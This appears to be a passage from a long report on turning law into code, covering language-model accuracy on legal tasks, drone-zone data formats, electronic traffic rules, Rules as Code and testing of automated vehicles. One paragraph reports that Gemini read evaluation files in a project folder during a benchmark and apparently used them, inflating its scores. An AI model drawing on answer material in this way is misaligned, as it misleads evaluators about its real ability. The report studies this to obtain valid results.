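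A refusal is useful when errors are expensive. The researchers assigned a cost of $270 to each unanswered case, roughly what an average American spends on filing taxes. If the system overstated the tax, the cost was the full excess. If it understated the tax by a large amount, the cost was 20% of the shortfall, as under American penalty rules. By this measure, GPT-5's errors and refusals cost an average of $299 per case with direct answers and $123 with programs. The $299 figure is very uncertain because a few huge errors can dominate the average.

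The cost fell to about $16 when GPT-5 received five similar worked cases and statutes that people had already translated into Prolog, so it had to translate only the facts of each case. This was the best result, but it depends on someone having first encoded the law correctly.

Running the direct method twice and accepting only matching answers also helped. GPT-5 got 73 cases right, gave the same wrong answer twice in 9, and left 18 unanswered. Comparing the two runs thus caught most of the errors.

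Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DeonticBench*, extended the comparison to 6,232 tasks on federal taxes, airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals. They tested models up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, on small sets of especially hard cases. GPT-5.1 scored as follows, out of 100:

| Hard cases | Direct | Program | Program, with examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
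| Tax calculations | 15.9 | 44.0 | 33.1 |
| Baggage fees | 28.4 | 40.2 | 52.3 |
| Housing law | 18.4 | 41.2 | 46.8 |
| Yes-or-no tax questions | 54.0 | 20.2 | 28.7 |
| Immigration appeals | 71.5 | 65.9 | 61.4 |

The first two rows give the percentage of correct answers. The others use macro-F1, a score that gives "yes" and "no" cases equal weight. Using programs improved scores on calculations and housing law but lowered them on the other yes-or-no questions. Each set had only 28 to 80 cases, so the scores are imprecise. For example, the 44.0 for tax calculations could plausibly be anywhere from 28.5 to 59.9. None of these figures measures performance on ordinary cases.

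Many of the failures were programs that ran but gave a wrong answer, and the causes differed by subject. In the housing cases that three leading models got wrong on every attempt, more than 93% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In tax calculations, the most common error was recording a fact incorrectly, such as a person's filing status. For baggage fees, the models usually had the right rule and facts but got a threshold or a calculation wrong. Prolog does the arithmetic exactly as the model wrote it, so it cannot correct a wrong formula.

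The methods also treat missing information differently. Suppose residents over 65 are entitled to a discount, and the only fact given is that Anna is 70. Her entitlement remains open because nothing establishes that she is a resident. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that models answering directly often treat such conclusions as established, apparently by relying on unstated assumptions. A solver working from a formal version of the text left many more cases undecided. That is safer when a wrong "yes" does harm, but it can delay a benefit over a fact that any caseworker would take for granted.

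### Repeating and rewording the question

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) repeatedly asked models which side should win each of a set of legal disputes, using the same wording every time. It measured stability as the share of runs that returned the most common answer, so 14 identical answers out of 20 is 70%. Models sometimes reached opposite conclusions. A legal expert who read pairs of these opposing answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. A judge or caseworker who saw only one answer would therefore have no reason to suspect that another run might favour the other side.

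Rewording is a harder test. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) paraphrased tax cases without changing their meaning. In other versions they changed numbers in the cases, the rules or both, and recalculated the correct answers. Models' direct answers were less stable under these changes than those from a model combined with a Prolog solver. The comparison somewhat favoured the solver, because the solver used statutes that people had encoded.

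Memorization may explain part of the instability. The tax cases have been public since 2020, so they may have been in the models' training data. To test this, the researchers showed models an original case among paraphrases and asked which version was in the dataset. They concluded that prior exposure to the cases had inflated some scores. A memorized answer can look like a correct application of the law, but changing the tax rate can reveal the difference.

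Changing the prompt can also change a model's answers. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on rules with nested exceptions, including an invented statute on certifying spacecraft crew. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases correctly (90%) and rejected someone who qualified in the other seven. The researchers then rewrote the prompt to make the model consider each exemption separately. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now accepted 20 people who did not qualify, and accuracy dropped to 65%.

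The researchers ran the seven failed cases ten more times each with the original prompt, and all 70 answers were wrong. A month later, the model answered most of the same cases correctly, though its name was unchanged and no new version had been announced. The update improved the results, but an agency that had tested the model in March would have been using a different one in April without knowing it.

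Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, a company that sells the alternative, in which a model writes the rules once, people review them and a solver applies them. The company's engine scored 100% on the company's own benchmark, but the answer key came from the same kind of formal rules, so this mainly shows that the engine is consistent. Better evidence comes from 949 cases in an outside benchmark, on which the engine was also more accurate than three leading models.

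A model that reads a statute the same way every time may still read it differently than people would. American courts often ask how an ordinary speaker would understand a statute, and some judges have consulted language models to find out. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared models' answers to such questions with people's judgements and found at best a moderate correlation. This mismatch matters most for open-textured terms, such as "vehicle" when the question is whether it covers roller skates, because the statute's wording gives a model little other guidance.

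### Models from late 2026

Most of the scores above come from models that better ones have since replaced, so they do not show the limits of current models. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested several of the newest models on Thai legal questions in 17 fields. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest at 7.78, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 7.68 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 7.55. Muse Glimmer 30B, the best of the 13 models in the benchmark's main protocol, scored 4.93.

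Even from memory alone, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40, higher than any open-weight model with a search tool. But answering from memory carries a legal risk, because the model may apply a version of the law that the legislature has since amended, and its answer will read as well as one based on current law.

Bae tested how well models handle such changes when they write code. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B wrote programs to decide whether Korean companies counted as small or medium-sized on a given date. Bae graded the programs against 10,901 statements from listed companies' annual reports. These statements show how companies applied the law, which is not always how a court would apply it, but they do not depend on the grader's own reading.

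The hard part was a provision at the end of a 2014 amendment, which the main text of the statute does not mention. It let companies that had been small under the old rules keep that status until 31 March 2018, even if they exceeded the new limits. One generated program, written without the provision, gave these companies a three-year grace period from a different section. Until 2018 the program produced the right status for the wrong legal reason, so it would have passed a test using earlier years. On Bae's reading of the law, its results differ from the correct ones after that date, because companies covered by the 2014 provision cannot also use the grace period.

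Bae also compared ways of selecting which provisions to give the models, and no method was better than the others for all four models. For three of them, the advantage of Bae's own method shrank when the records served as the answer key instead of Bae's reading.

Bae restarted the experiment because Gemini could access the project's folder in the first round. Names of evaluation files appeared in 33 of 78 logs. Without any legal text, Gemini gave the correct revenue limit every time in that round, but only 60% of the time after Bae isolated it from the folder. The 60% suggests that the model had already learned much of the law in training, and the drop suggests that it had also used information from the folder in the first round.

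### Whether people do better

People often encode legal rules incorrectly too, and 13 of the 15 bankruptcy tools were faulty. A model that writes imperfect code could therefore still do better than an overworked contractor. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to give people and models the same provision to encode and grade both against the same independent answers.

Graus cites a 2023 study by Janatian and colleagues in which GPT-4 turned legislation into structured outlines for legal decision tools. Evaluators rated 60% of its outlines as equal to or better than ones made by hand. The study compared GPT-4 with people on the same task, but it used an old model and measured evaluators' preferences, not how often each kind of outline would lead to the wrong result in a case.

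The newer studies do not reliably compare how accurately people and models encode legal rules. Graus treated the experts' decision models as correct, so every disagreement counted against GPT-5.1, even if the experts had made the mistake. Bae tested a hand-written program against the same company records as the models' programs, and the hand-written program agreed with 89.1% of the records. But Bae was the only human coder and had adjusted the program's treatment of the grace period after seeing the records. The earlier experiments on speed limits, copyright and bankruptcy measured only people.

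Models have a clear advantage over human coders in the number of versions of a law they can produce. Hand-coding is slow, so few agencies would pay people for nine independent encodings of one law, but a model can write nine in an afternoon. A solver can then list the cases on which the versions disagree, and a lawyer can decide those cases. This method misses any error that all nine versions share, and shared errors are more likely if the versions come from the same model.

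## Official rules published as code

The authority that made a law could settle its interpretation for every developer by publishing an official encoding, whereas a lawyer who compares nine encodings and picks the best reading settles it for only one program. In 2019, the International Transport Forum recommended that authorities make transport regulations readable by both machines and people "by default" where possible. It suggested the rules on who may use which part of a street or kerb as an example.

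Companies already digitise road rules. They work from signs, signals and painted zones, which are based on documents, typically on paper, scattered across many government bodies. According to ISO/TC 204, a developer of automated vehicles has to repeat this work for thousands of jurisdictions. Its 2021 draft gives the example of delivery robots, which could travel at up to 12 mph in Pennsylvania and 15 mph in Florida, and could weigh up to 550 pounds in Pennsylvania but only 120 pounds in Washington.

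Many authorities have started by publishing their legal texts in a better format. The Forum counted 782 authorities that had put rules, or were exploring putting them, on GitHub, a site where programmers share and track changes to code. In Washington, DC, the GitHub version has the same authority as the printed one. Publishing rules this way lets software find the current wording reliably, but a developer still has to interpret it.

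### Los Angeles's Mobility Data Specification

The Forum named the Mobility Data Specification as its example of a machine-readable rule when it presented its report to transport ministers. The Los Angeles Department of Transportation introduced the specification in 2018, when the city urgently needed a way to regulate shared scooters and bicycles.

The specification defines two interfaces for exchanging data between the city's computers and a company's. Through the agency interface, the city publishes which uses it allows at a given place and time, on what conditions and sometimes at what price. Through the provider interface, companies report where their vehicles have been.

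If the city bans scooter parking on one stretch of pavement on Saturdays, every company receives the same coordinates and hours through the specification. The companies don't each have to notice the sign, decide where the stretch begins and ends, and draw it on their own maps. The city can also check the trip records for scooters left there. By the time of the Forum's report, more than 18 North American cities had fully implemented the specification.

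The trip records caused a dispute over privacy. They contain no names, but they include each vehicle's identifier, route and travel times. The International Transport Forum gives the example of scooter trips between a secondary school and a family planning clinic, where the riders might not be hard to identify. Los Angeles classified the raw data as confidential, required police to have a court order or similar legal process to access it, and promised to aggregate or destroy records it no longer needed. The Forum thought data aggregated before collection could serve some of the same planning purposes. It also questioned why scooters should face stricter reporting requirements than cars, which cause far more congestion.

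A city can publish its rules without collecting anyone's route, so this objection applies to only half of the specification. But without the routes, the city would lose its quickest way to check whether companies follow the rules.

### A drone zone, field by field

European Union law already requires official encodings for one kind of rule, drone zones. A member state that defines these zones must publish them, with their period of validity, in "a common unique digital format", as quoted in the *Technical Specification for Geographical Zones and U-Space data provision and exchange* (2024) from EUROCAE, which writes specifications for aviation equipment. ERTICO reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency chose EUROCAE's ED-269 standard as the format in 2022. EUROCAE published a newer specification, ED-318, in February 2024.

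Switzerland, which has applied the EU's drone rules since 2023, bases its records on ED-318. Imoberdorf and Poli (2025), in *Zone geografiche UAS*, list every field. For an invented zone around a small airfield, the main ones might read:

| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `identifier`, `country` | `LSX0001`, `CHE` | The zone's code and the state that declared it |
| `type` | `REQ_AUTHORIZATION` | Flights need authorisation |
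| `restrictionConditions` | `REC02b` | Only drones over 250 grams need it |
| `reason` | `AIR_TRAFFIC` | The zone exists because of other aircraft |
| `coordinatesPolygon` | A list of corners | The boundary on the ground |
| `lower`, `upper` | 0 and 300 metres above ground | The bottom and top of the zone |
| `startTime`, `endEvent` | 06:00, `SS` | The zone applies from 6 a.m. until sunset |
| `purpose`, `intervalBefore` | `AUTHORIZATION`, `P02DT00H00M` | Pilots must apply to the named authority two days ahead |
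| `message` | Up to 1,000 characters | Text for the pilot to read |

These fields specify most of what the developer in the runway example had to guess. The polygon defines the shape, the time fields replace the word "active", and the upper limit gives the missing ceiling. If the authority draws a circle instead, the specification defines its radius as a distance along the Earth's surface, not in a straight line.

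Developers must also choose which parts of a record their program checks. A program that checks only `type` would wrongly require a permit for a 249-gram drone, because the weight limit is in a separate code. Developers can handle that code, since Switzerland uses a short fixed list. They cannot do the same for `CONDITIONAL` zones, where flying is "permitted under certain conditions". In the Swiss records, a standard note refers the pilot to the message for those conditions. The message is written in ordinary prose, so a drone cannot apply the conditions even though the record is machine-readable.

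The Swiss record also has no dedicated field for the legal provision on which a zone is based. When the authorities convert their data for publication, they drop the field that shows whether the rule is federal or cantonal. A pilot who doubts that a zone is lawful can find the responsible authority's web address in the record, but not the provision itself.

### How France filled the gaps

Officials have to interpret the law when they fill in these records, just as private developers do. The *Guide d’utilisation du jeu de données zones géographiques UAS* (2022), from SIA, the French aeronautical information service, sets out many of the service's choices for the older ED-269 format.

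Some restricted areas have a published position but no published boundary. SIA draws a circle around each position with a radius of 3,700 metres, which covers about 43 square kilometres. The radius is 500 metres around sites marked with a ban on low flying. The choice is reasonable because the drone needs some boundary, but SIA set these particular boundaries when it encoded the rules.

SIA also had to convert flight levels into metres. A flight level is a height that pilots read from air pressure, so its true height changes with the weather. At standard pressure, 1,013 hectopascals, flight level 65 is 6,500 feet, or about 1,981 metres. SIA assumes that the pressure could be as low as 960 when it sets the bottom of a zone and as high as 1,050 when it sets the top, at 28 feet per hectopascal:

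bottom = (6,500 + (960 − 1,013) × 28) / 3.2808 ≈ 1,529 metres

top = (6,500 + (1,050 − 1,013) × 28) / 3.2808 ≈ 2,297 metres

A zone that starts at flight level 65 therefore begins 452 metres lower in the data than it would on a day with standard pressure, and a zone that ends at that level extends 316 metres higher. Like the margin around the 1,000-metre fence, this bars some lawful flights to avoid allowing unlawful ones, but here anyone can read the formula and object to it.

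The guide's code for civil control zones, the controlled airspace around airports, contradicts the message attached to it. SIA codes these zones as `PROHIBITED`, but the message bans only flights above 50 metres without permission from air traffic control. A drone at 40 metres, with no other zone in the way, would therefore comply with the message but still violate the coded rule. If the message is correct, the restriction field misinterprets the rule, and every manufacturer that relies on that field alone will copy the error.

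### How the data reach a drone

SIA updates its file every 28 days, on the international schedule for aeronautical information. Around each update, it publishes both the current and the next version, with the effective date in the file name. A drone or its app has to download the new file. According to DroneXL's *EASA introduces standard for European drone map to clear confusion* (2022), the plan was for the map to refresh automatically whenever it had an internet connection.

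If an authority creates a zone three days after an update, the regular file will omit it for 25 days. Pilots must therefore also check aviation authorities' short-notice warnings. The French file records whether a zone is permanent, but the zone's activation hours appear only in the aeronautical publications.

When a drone-zone file conflicts with the law, the pilot has to follow the law. France's aeronautical information service (SIA) does not guarantee data that do not come directly from its official aeronautical publication, and it holds pilots responsible for restrictions missing from the file. The Irish Aviation Authority's *UAS Geographical Zones* publishes Ireland's zones in the EU's format with the warning "reference only, not to be used for navigation". A state can therefore meet its duty to publish the zones as data without letting anyone rely on that data.

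Manufacturers have nevertheless come to depend on these files. In *Geofencing DJI* (2023), the Swiss regulator FOCA warned pilots that a manufacturer's limits might differ from national law. DJI then began replacing its own zones with national data, starting in ten countries (DJI, 2024). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA and DJI collaborate to improve awareness of safe and legal drone* reports that DJI drones with an EU class label have relied only on official zones since January 2026, and that DJI has removed its earlier data. The manufacturer still decides whether the drone warns the pilot or blocks the flight, because none of the fields in the files specifies this.

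Countries have also been building the public part of the system. In Spain, the air navigation provider ENAIRE's *Especificación de intercambio de datos de Zonas Geográficas UAS* (2024) sets out how the bodies responsible for zones must submit their data. The Czech Republic replaced its old map in September 2025 with DroneMap, the official public source for mandatory zones, according to the Czech Ministry of Transport's *New digital map DroneMap in operation* (2025). A joint European map is less advanced. In mid-2026, EASA offered an ED-318 map for demonstration, not flight planning, with data from only Ireland and Spain.

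### Electronic traffic regulations

Road rules are harder to publish because there are more of them and more bodies make them. One car park can be subject to national, local and private rules at the same time. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2025), part of the ISO 24315 series, describes METR (management of electronic traffic regulations), a system for distributing such rules.

METR does not prescribe a single file format. Regions can adapt existing formats for road data, provided these can carry the necessary information. ISO does list what a rule maker has to define to make a rule unambiguous. For an invented lorry ban, that might be:

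| What the rule must make clear | Example |
|---|---|
| Where it applies | Mill Lane, from the bridge to the school |
| When it applies | Weekdays from 7:00 to 19:00, starting on 1 March |
| Whom it applies to | Lorries over 7.5 tonnes |
| What its terms mean | Whether "7.5 tonnes" is the lorry's actual weight or its maximum permitted weight |
| Which rule takes precedence | A county diversion order overrides the ban |

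After the town enacts the ban, a translator, who may work for the town or another organisation, turns it into an electronic record. A designated body digitally signs the record. A distributor collects the records for an area and makes them available to vehicles. Each vehicle checks the signature before it uses the rule.

The lorry's software can "pull" most permanent rules by downloading them before the journey. If a crash closes a lane an hour later, the downloaded rules are out of date but still look current. The authority then has to "push" the closure to nearby vehicles, often from a roadside transmitter. ISO also provides for degraded and fallback modes.

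A valid signature shows which body signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the translator understood the ban. If the town meant maximum permitted weight and the translator wrote actual weight, an empty 12-tonne lorry that weighs 6 tonnes will pass the check and drive down Mill Lane unlawfully. ISO/TC 204 therefore wanted rule makers to be able to audit the encoding themselves. Auditing is harder where authorities never publish their regulations centrally and an intermediary may have to encode the rules for them.

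### When the record and the sign disagree

If roadworkers put up a 50 km/h sign but the electronic record still gives 80, METR lets the car report the discrepancy. Somebody then investigates and corrects the sign or the record, whichever is wrong. The correction helps later cars, but the first car needs a speed limit immediately.

ISO leaves the legal effect of electronic rules to national or local law. It notes that many places are starting with records that only supplement the signs. In 2019 the International Transport Forum found that the sign or printed rule prevailed over its digital version "in almost every case". The EU's speed assistance rules likewise give a numbered sign priority over other information in the car.

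Giving signs priority protects drivers who cannot see the database. But it also requires automated cars to keep reading signs, and risk misreading them, even where the database is perfect. If the law gave the database priority, human drivers would need access to it, and a hacked or outdated database could change the law for a whole town. For now, the database is therefore most useful as a second source for detecting misread or missing signs.

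METR is much less established than drone zone data. In its 2021 draft, the committee hoped to finish the work by the end of 2024. The operational concept, planned as the first product, appeared in October 2025, and ISO listed the documents detailing each component's requirements as still to come. An authority that adopts METR in 2026 therefore still has to work out much of its own version.

### Drafting the text and the code together

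Drone zones and lorry bans are encoded after the rules are finished. In Rules as Code, the people who write a law also write its encoding, so a problem found in one can lead to a change in the other before the law takes effect. *Cracking the Code*, a 2020 OECD working paper, helped to popularise the idea.

New Zealand tried writing official rules as code in 2018, when the government's Service Innovation Lab put policy analysts, legislative drafters, service designers and software developers on one team. According to the International Transport Forum's summary, the lab learned that the team should first agree on the concepts and decisions in the policy, then use that shared model as a blueprint for both the text and the code. The lab also found that existing laws written without code in mind are hard to encode, and that some legislation is unsuitable for machines.

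One of the laws it worked on gives people on low incomes a rebate on their local property tax, known as rates. Leaving out the maximum rebate and the allowance for dependants, the formula is:

rebate = ⅔ × (rates − $160) − $1 for each $8 of income above a threshold

With rates of $1,000, a threshold of $25,000 and an income of $26,600, the rebate is $560 − $200 = $360. If the income is instead $12 above the threshold, a program that divides by eight deducts $1.50, whereas one that counts complete amounts of $8 deducts $1. The difference is tiny, but on a joint team the developer can point it out, and the drafter can add the word "complete".

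The lab closed in 2020, and joint drafting does not appear to have become New Zealand's normal practice. In 2021, New Zealand researchers Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes concluded that an encoding is one interpretation of a law and should not itself be enacted as law.

Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office took a more modest approach, which its drafter Matthew Waddington has promoted. Drafters mark the logical structure of a provision without trying to define every term. Consider the invented rule "an operator must hold a licence and be over 18 or be supervised". It can mean either of two things:

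```
(licence and over_18) or supervised
licence and (over_18 or supervised)
```

Only the first version allows a supervised 16-year-old without a licence to fly. Marking the structure makes the drafter choose between them, and the drafter can then rewrite the sentence. A court would still have to interpret "supervised". The project produced demonstrations and drafting advice, but Jersey does not appear to have given any encoding legal force.

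This approach would have revealed the missing ranking between the two traffic-light rules, but it leaves a car's developer to interpret the open-ended words. Full encoding helps the machine more and settles more of the law in advance.

### Objections to official code

Mireille Hildebrandt, the legal scholar who led the COHUBICOL project, objects that encoding a law freezes one reading of it. Someone whose case nobody foresaw can ask a court to read a written law differently, and the court can do so once it knows the facts. A program cannot change its reading to fit the case, and if that reading is official, people may stop looking for alternatives.

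Authorities can revise code, and France does so every 28 days, but a new version normally changes only what happens from then on, whereas a court can give the person in front of it a different result. A polygon settles in advance very little that anyone would want to argue about, so the objection matters less there than for an official test of the "legitimate operational purpose" in German drone law, which would settle a great deal.

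Laurence Diver, who also worked on COHUBICOL, argues that a rule has legal effect because of institutions, such as a legislature that enacts it and courts that uphold it. Running a program does not create that effect. In the French control zones, for example, a flight at 40 metres does not become illegal just because the `PROHIBITED` code keeps a drone from taking off, and a hobbyist cannot make flying in a zone legal by deleting it from the file.

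A legislature could give an encoding the force of law, as Washington, DC, did for its online text. That would settle which version prevails, but it would still be consistent with Diver's argument, because the legal effect would come from the legislature's decision. It would also make the next objection more serious.

Legislators can read the laws they vote on, but few could check the 7,000 lines of Catala code for French housing benefit. If such code became law, they would be approving decisions they did not know about. One remedy is to attach worked cases, such as what a family with two children and a given income would receive. Legislators could debate those results without reading any code, though the cases would cover only the situations that somebody thought to include.

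There is also a moral objection to vehicles treating official rules as hard limits. The law would then determine what people can do rather than what they should do, and some scholars fear that this weakens people's self-restraint. The International Transport Forum recounts a parallel argument about station gates. A passenger can jump a low turnstile, so paying remains a choice, but a full-height gate removes that choice.

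The main defence of publication is that governments already rely on code, and the public never sees most of it. The invented question about beggars in Colorado and the averaging in Robodebt were interpretations of the law, even if nobody called them that. A benefits agency that keeps its code secret still fixes its interpretation in that code, where it is harder to find and challenge. This is a good argument for publishing the code an agency uses, but a weaker one for telling everybody else to use it.

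### One public reading in place of many private ones

When an authority publishes a rule as code, it interprets the rule instead of leaving that to the manufacturer, although the official who does the encoding is not always the person who wrote the rule. France's 3,700-metre circles, for example, came from the service that publishes the data. The official who fills in a data field may have no more legal training than a manufacturer's developer, but can at least ask the ministry what it meant by the rule.

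Publishing official rules as code also changes how errors spread. Suppose ten manufacturers have equal shares of the market, and each independently has a 10% chance of misreading a rule. The chance that at least one gets it wrong is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, but the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. If they all use an official file with the same 10% chance of error, there is a 10% chance that all ten will be wrong; otherwise all ten will be right. The expected share of faulty drones is 10% in both cases.

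Publishing an official file therefore helps only if the authority interprets the rule more accurately than the manufacturers would, or corrects mistakes faster. The authority can correct mistakes more easily, because one new file fixes every drone that downloads it, but it may take longer to notice them. When ten manufacturers encode a rule separately, a pilot whose drone won't take off can see another brand fly from the same field. If both drones use the same official file, neither takes off, and the pilot has to compare the record with the law to discover that the flight was legal.

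## Checking an interpretation and answering for its errors

Developers can check an interpretation of the law before anyone relies on it. With hand-coded rules, they can compare the code with the statute. A learned system has no written rules to compare, so testers have to judge its behavior.

### Legal alignment in six steps

Witt and colleagues turned the way Australian courts read statutes into a procedure for coders, which they call legal alignment:

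1. Read the provision and list its conditions.
2. Read it in context, including the Act's definitions, explanatory memoranda and court decisions.
3. Work out what Parliament wanted the provision to achieve.
4. If doubt remains, apply the courts' standard presumptions, such as the one that a general word at the end of a list covers only things like those before it.
5. Return to the text and write the code.
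6. Test the code on cases, preferably ones that courts have decided.

Section 36 of Australia's Copyright Act, for example, covers people who authorise someone else to infringe copyright. The matters a court must consider "include" three listed in the section, one of which is the person's power to prevent the infringement. A coder who stopped at step 1 might write exactly three conditions. But "include" introduces examples, so a court can weigh other matters, and the code has to allow for them.

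Coders can skip some steps for a simple provision, such as the one that extends "Parliament" to state legislatures. They always need the second step, because context can change the meaning of words that look clear. The programmer who took the definition of "dependents" from tax guidance would probably have found the right one by reading more of the Bankruptcy Code.

Legal alignment finds misreadings well but often misses typing errors. Witt's team tried the sixth step with only a few court decisions, so nobody knows how many misreadings the procedure catches. Two careful lawyers can also follow all six steps and still disagree.

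### A two-year-old in a taxi

McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, translated British road rules into structured English and then into formulas. One rule covers children who are at least three and are under 14 or under 1.35 metres tall. If no child seat is available, in a taxi for example, they must use an adult belt. In simplified notation, the published formula is:

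```
adult_belt = (aged_3_or_over or under_14 or under_135cm)
             and no_child_seat
```

The first `or` is wrong. A two-year-old is under 14, so the formula requires an adult belt. Another formula lets a child under three travel unrestrained in a taxi that has no suitable seat. The program therefore gives two incompatible answers for the same child.

The researchers built a model from these formulas and validated it by entering the facts each formula required. This tested the model only against the formulas, so it could not show whether the formulas represented the rule correctly.

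A second, independent encoding would probably have exposed the error, just as comparing several model-written versions of a law exposes their disagreements. The formulas use 11 yes-or-no facts, so a computer can compare the two encodings on all 2,048 combinations almost instantly, although many combinations are impossible, such as a person who is both a baby and over 14. Each disagreement is either a mistake by one coder or a real ambiguity in the law.

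Comparing two coders' work does not catch errors they share. The same paper summarises the lighting rule as requiring sidelights "between sunrise and sunset", which is the wrong way round. Two coders working from that summary would agree, and both would write code that requires sidelights by day but not at night. Each coder should therefore work from the law itself.

Test cases written by a lawyer can catch a shared error if the lawyer decides the right answers before seeing the program's. The most useful cases are those on either side of a point where the answer should change, such as the day before a third birthday and the birthday itself. Another useful case is a ten-year-old who is 1.40 metres tall. Under British law, children no longer need a child seat once they reach either 1.35 metres or their 12th birthday, so this child needs only an adult belt. The structured English requires a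 child seat because the child is under 14.

Some borderline cases have no settled answer. For example, the rule also excuses a missing child seat on a short trip made out of "unexpected necessity". Collecting a neighbour's child after an accident probably qualifies, but having left the seat at home may not. For the second case, the lawyer can set "refer to a person" as the expected answer, so a program that returns yes or no fails the test. Witt's coders marked terms like this with an asterisk and a note to check the case law.

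They also labelled rules by section, so `s40_2` encodes section 40(2). Such links help a reviewer find code that has no legal source, like Colorado's question about beggars, and provisions that nobody coded. After an amendment, the reviewer can use them to find the lines to reread. But a coder can link a rule to the right section and still have misunderstood it.

### Testing cars against the road rules

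In a scenario test, testers set up a situation, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, and record what the vehicle does. This can reveal wrong behaviour only in the situations they test, and it doesn't reveal the cause. In a conformance test, testers instead go through the legal rules one at a time and check the vehicle against each, which can also reveal rules that the developers overlooked.

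McLachlan and colleagues ran a conformance test on three production cars over three weeks in the London area. They divided 23 Highway Code rules into 28 requirements. To test the cars' response to pedestrians, they drove at a padded mannequin at 20 mph. Some of the results were:

| Requirement | Vauxhall Insignia (2018) | Mitsubishi Shogun Sport (2019) | BMW 740Li (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads most speed limit signs | Yes | Not fitted | Yes |
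| Avoids crossing solid double lines | No | Not fitted | No |
| Recognises most pedestrians | Yes | Yes | No |
| Acts in time to avoid a pedestrian | No | Yes | No |
| Recognises pedestrian crossings | No | No | No |

The BMW, the newest and most advanced of the three, failed 13 of the 28 requirements. It repeatedly read one 30 mph sign as 80 mph, and the camera's reading apparently overrode the correct limit in the map. It would also change lanes across a double solid line. It never identified a pedestrian correctly, but in about 30% of cases it misclassified the person as a small vehicle and braked, which was the right action.

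These were driver assistance systems, and a person remained responsible for the driving. Several failures were missing features rather than misreadings of the law. For instance, no car could tell whether its owner had cleared snow off the roof. The total also depends on how the testers divided and scored the rules. The BMW recognised fixed stop signs but not the one a school crossing patrol held up, and the results table marks it as failing on stop signs.

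The cars are now six to eight years old, so the study is mainly of historical interest. Thatcham's 2026 tests used newer cars but covered only speed limits. Broader tests are planned. According to the UK government's consultation document *Automated vehicles* (2026), two British agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use to assess people, and will use it first for commercial pilot schemes of self-driving vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a stricter benchmark for automated lane keeping, based on a driver good enough to enter training as an examiner.

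### What 3,000 clean trials prove

The reasoning behind the 300 clean stops at stop signs also works for longer tests. Suppose a car passes through 3,000 junctions without breaking a rule, and the trials are independent. If its true violation rate is p per junction, the 95% upper bound is the value of p that gives such a clean run a 5% chance:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or about 1 in 1,000

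When testers see no violations, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. If the testers had seen one violation, the bound would be about 1 in 630.

The bound applies to the mix of junctions in the test. Suppose one junction in 10,000 has a stopped school bus, and the car illegally passes every such bus. Its overall violation rate is 1 in 10,000, well within the bound. The chance that 3,000 random junctions include no school bus is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%, so this car would probably pass the test. A fleet of these cars crossing a million junctions a day would illegally pass about 100 school buses daily.

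To get a bound of 1 in 1,000 for school buses, testers would need 3,000 clean trials with school buses.

Repeating the same trial adds little evidence. If testers drive through 30 junctions 100 times each, and the car always behaves the same way at the same junction, they effectively have only 30 trials. The upper bound is then about 9.5%. The result also applies only to the software version they tested.

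### Monitors that compare driving with a rule

A monitor is a program that checks a vehicle's behaviour against a formal rule, either during the drive or from a recording. For a stop line, it only has to remember whether the car has stopped:

```
if enters_approach:
    state = "must stop"
if state == "must stop" and stopped:
    state = "has stopped"
if crosses_line:
    if state == "must stop":
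        log("possible violation")
    state = "clear"
```

If a car rolls over the line at 2 mph, `stopped` never becomes true, and the monitor logs a possible violation, whether the car learned to roll or a developer coded the rolling stop. Unlike the explicit limits around a learned driving system, this monitor does not intervene.

A monitor can report only a "possible" violation, because the driver may have had an excuse. Sartor and colleagues built monitors into a simulation of junction rules. They distinguish rules containing "MUST", which correspond to offences, from advice such as "take extra care". Monitors suit the "MUST" rules much better, because someone would have to invent a measurable test for extra care.

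Like those explicit limits, a monitor that relies on the car's own camera fails when the camera misses the sign. A map or a roadside camera would give the monitor separate evidence. The monitor also applies any misreading written into its formula, just as THEMIS's guarantee covered only the regulator's file.

### Incident reports

Reports from the road can reveal situations that nobody thought to test. In July 2026, NHTSA said that driverless vehicles were driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. Popa (2026) reports in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* that the agency gave developers until the end of the month to present solutions.

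Comparing fleets requires knowing how far each has driven as well as how many incidents it has had. A fleet with 6 violations in 100,000 kilometres has five times the violation rate of one with 12 in a million. The International Transport Forum therefore wants authorities to require figures on distance and driving environment along with incident reports. It also wants reports of each time an automated system disengages during test operation, and suggests that data on near misses may be useful.

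Incident reports have two weaknesses. They come only after a violation has happened, and they depend on somebody noticing it. People readily report a blocked ambulance, but hardly anyone will report a car that rolls through an empty junction at night.

### Correcting a mistake

In hand-written code, a developer can find the faulty line, change it and rerun the tests. With the child seat formula, the developer might first change the first `or` to `and`. The two-year-old would still get an adult belt, because most programming languages group `and` before `or`, and the child is under 1.35 metres. The lawyer's test would catch this. A version that passes is:

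```
adult_belt = aged_3_or_over and under_12 and under_135cm
             and no_child_seat
```

Retraining a model is less precise, because the same internal numbers affect many behaviours. For example, a tiny model might decide whether a car waits behind a bus by adding 0.4 if the bus has stopped and 0.1 if its red lights are flashing. The car waits if the total exceeds 0.6. A stopped school bus with flashing lights scores only 0.5, so the car drives past.

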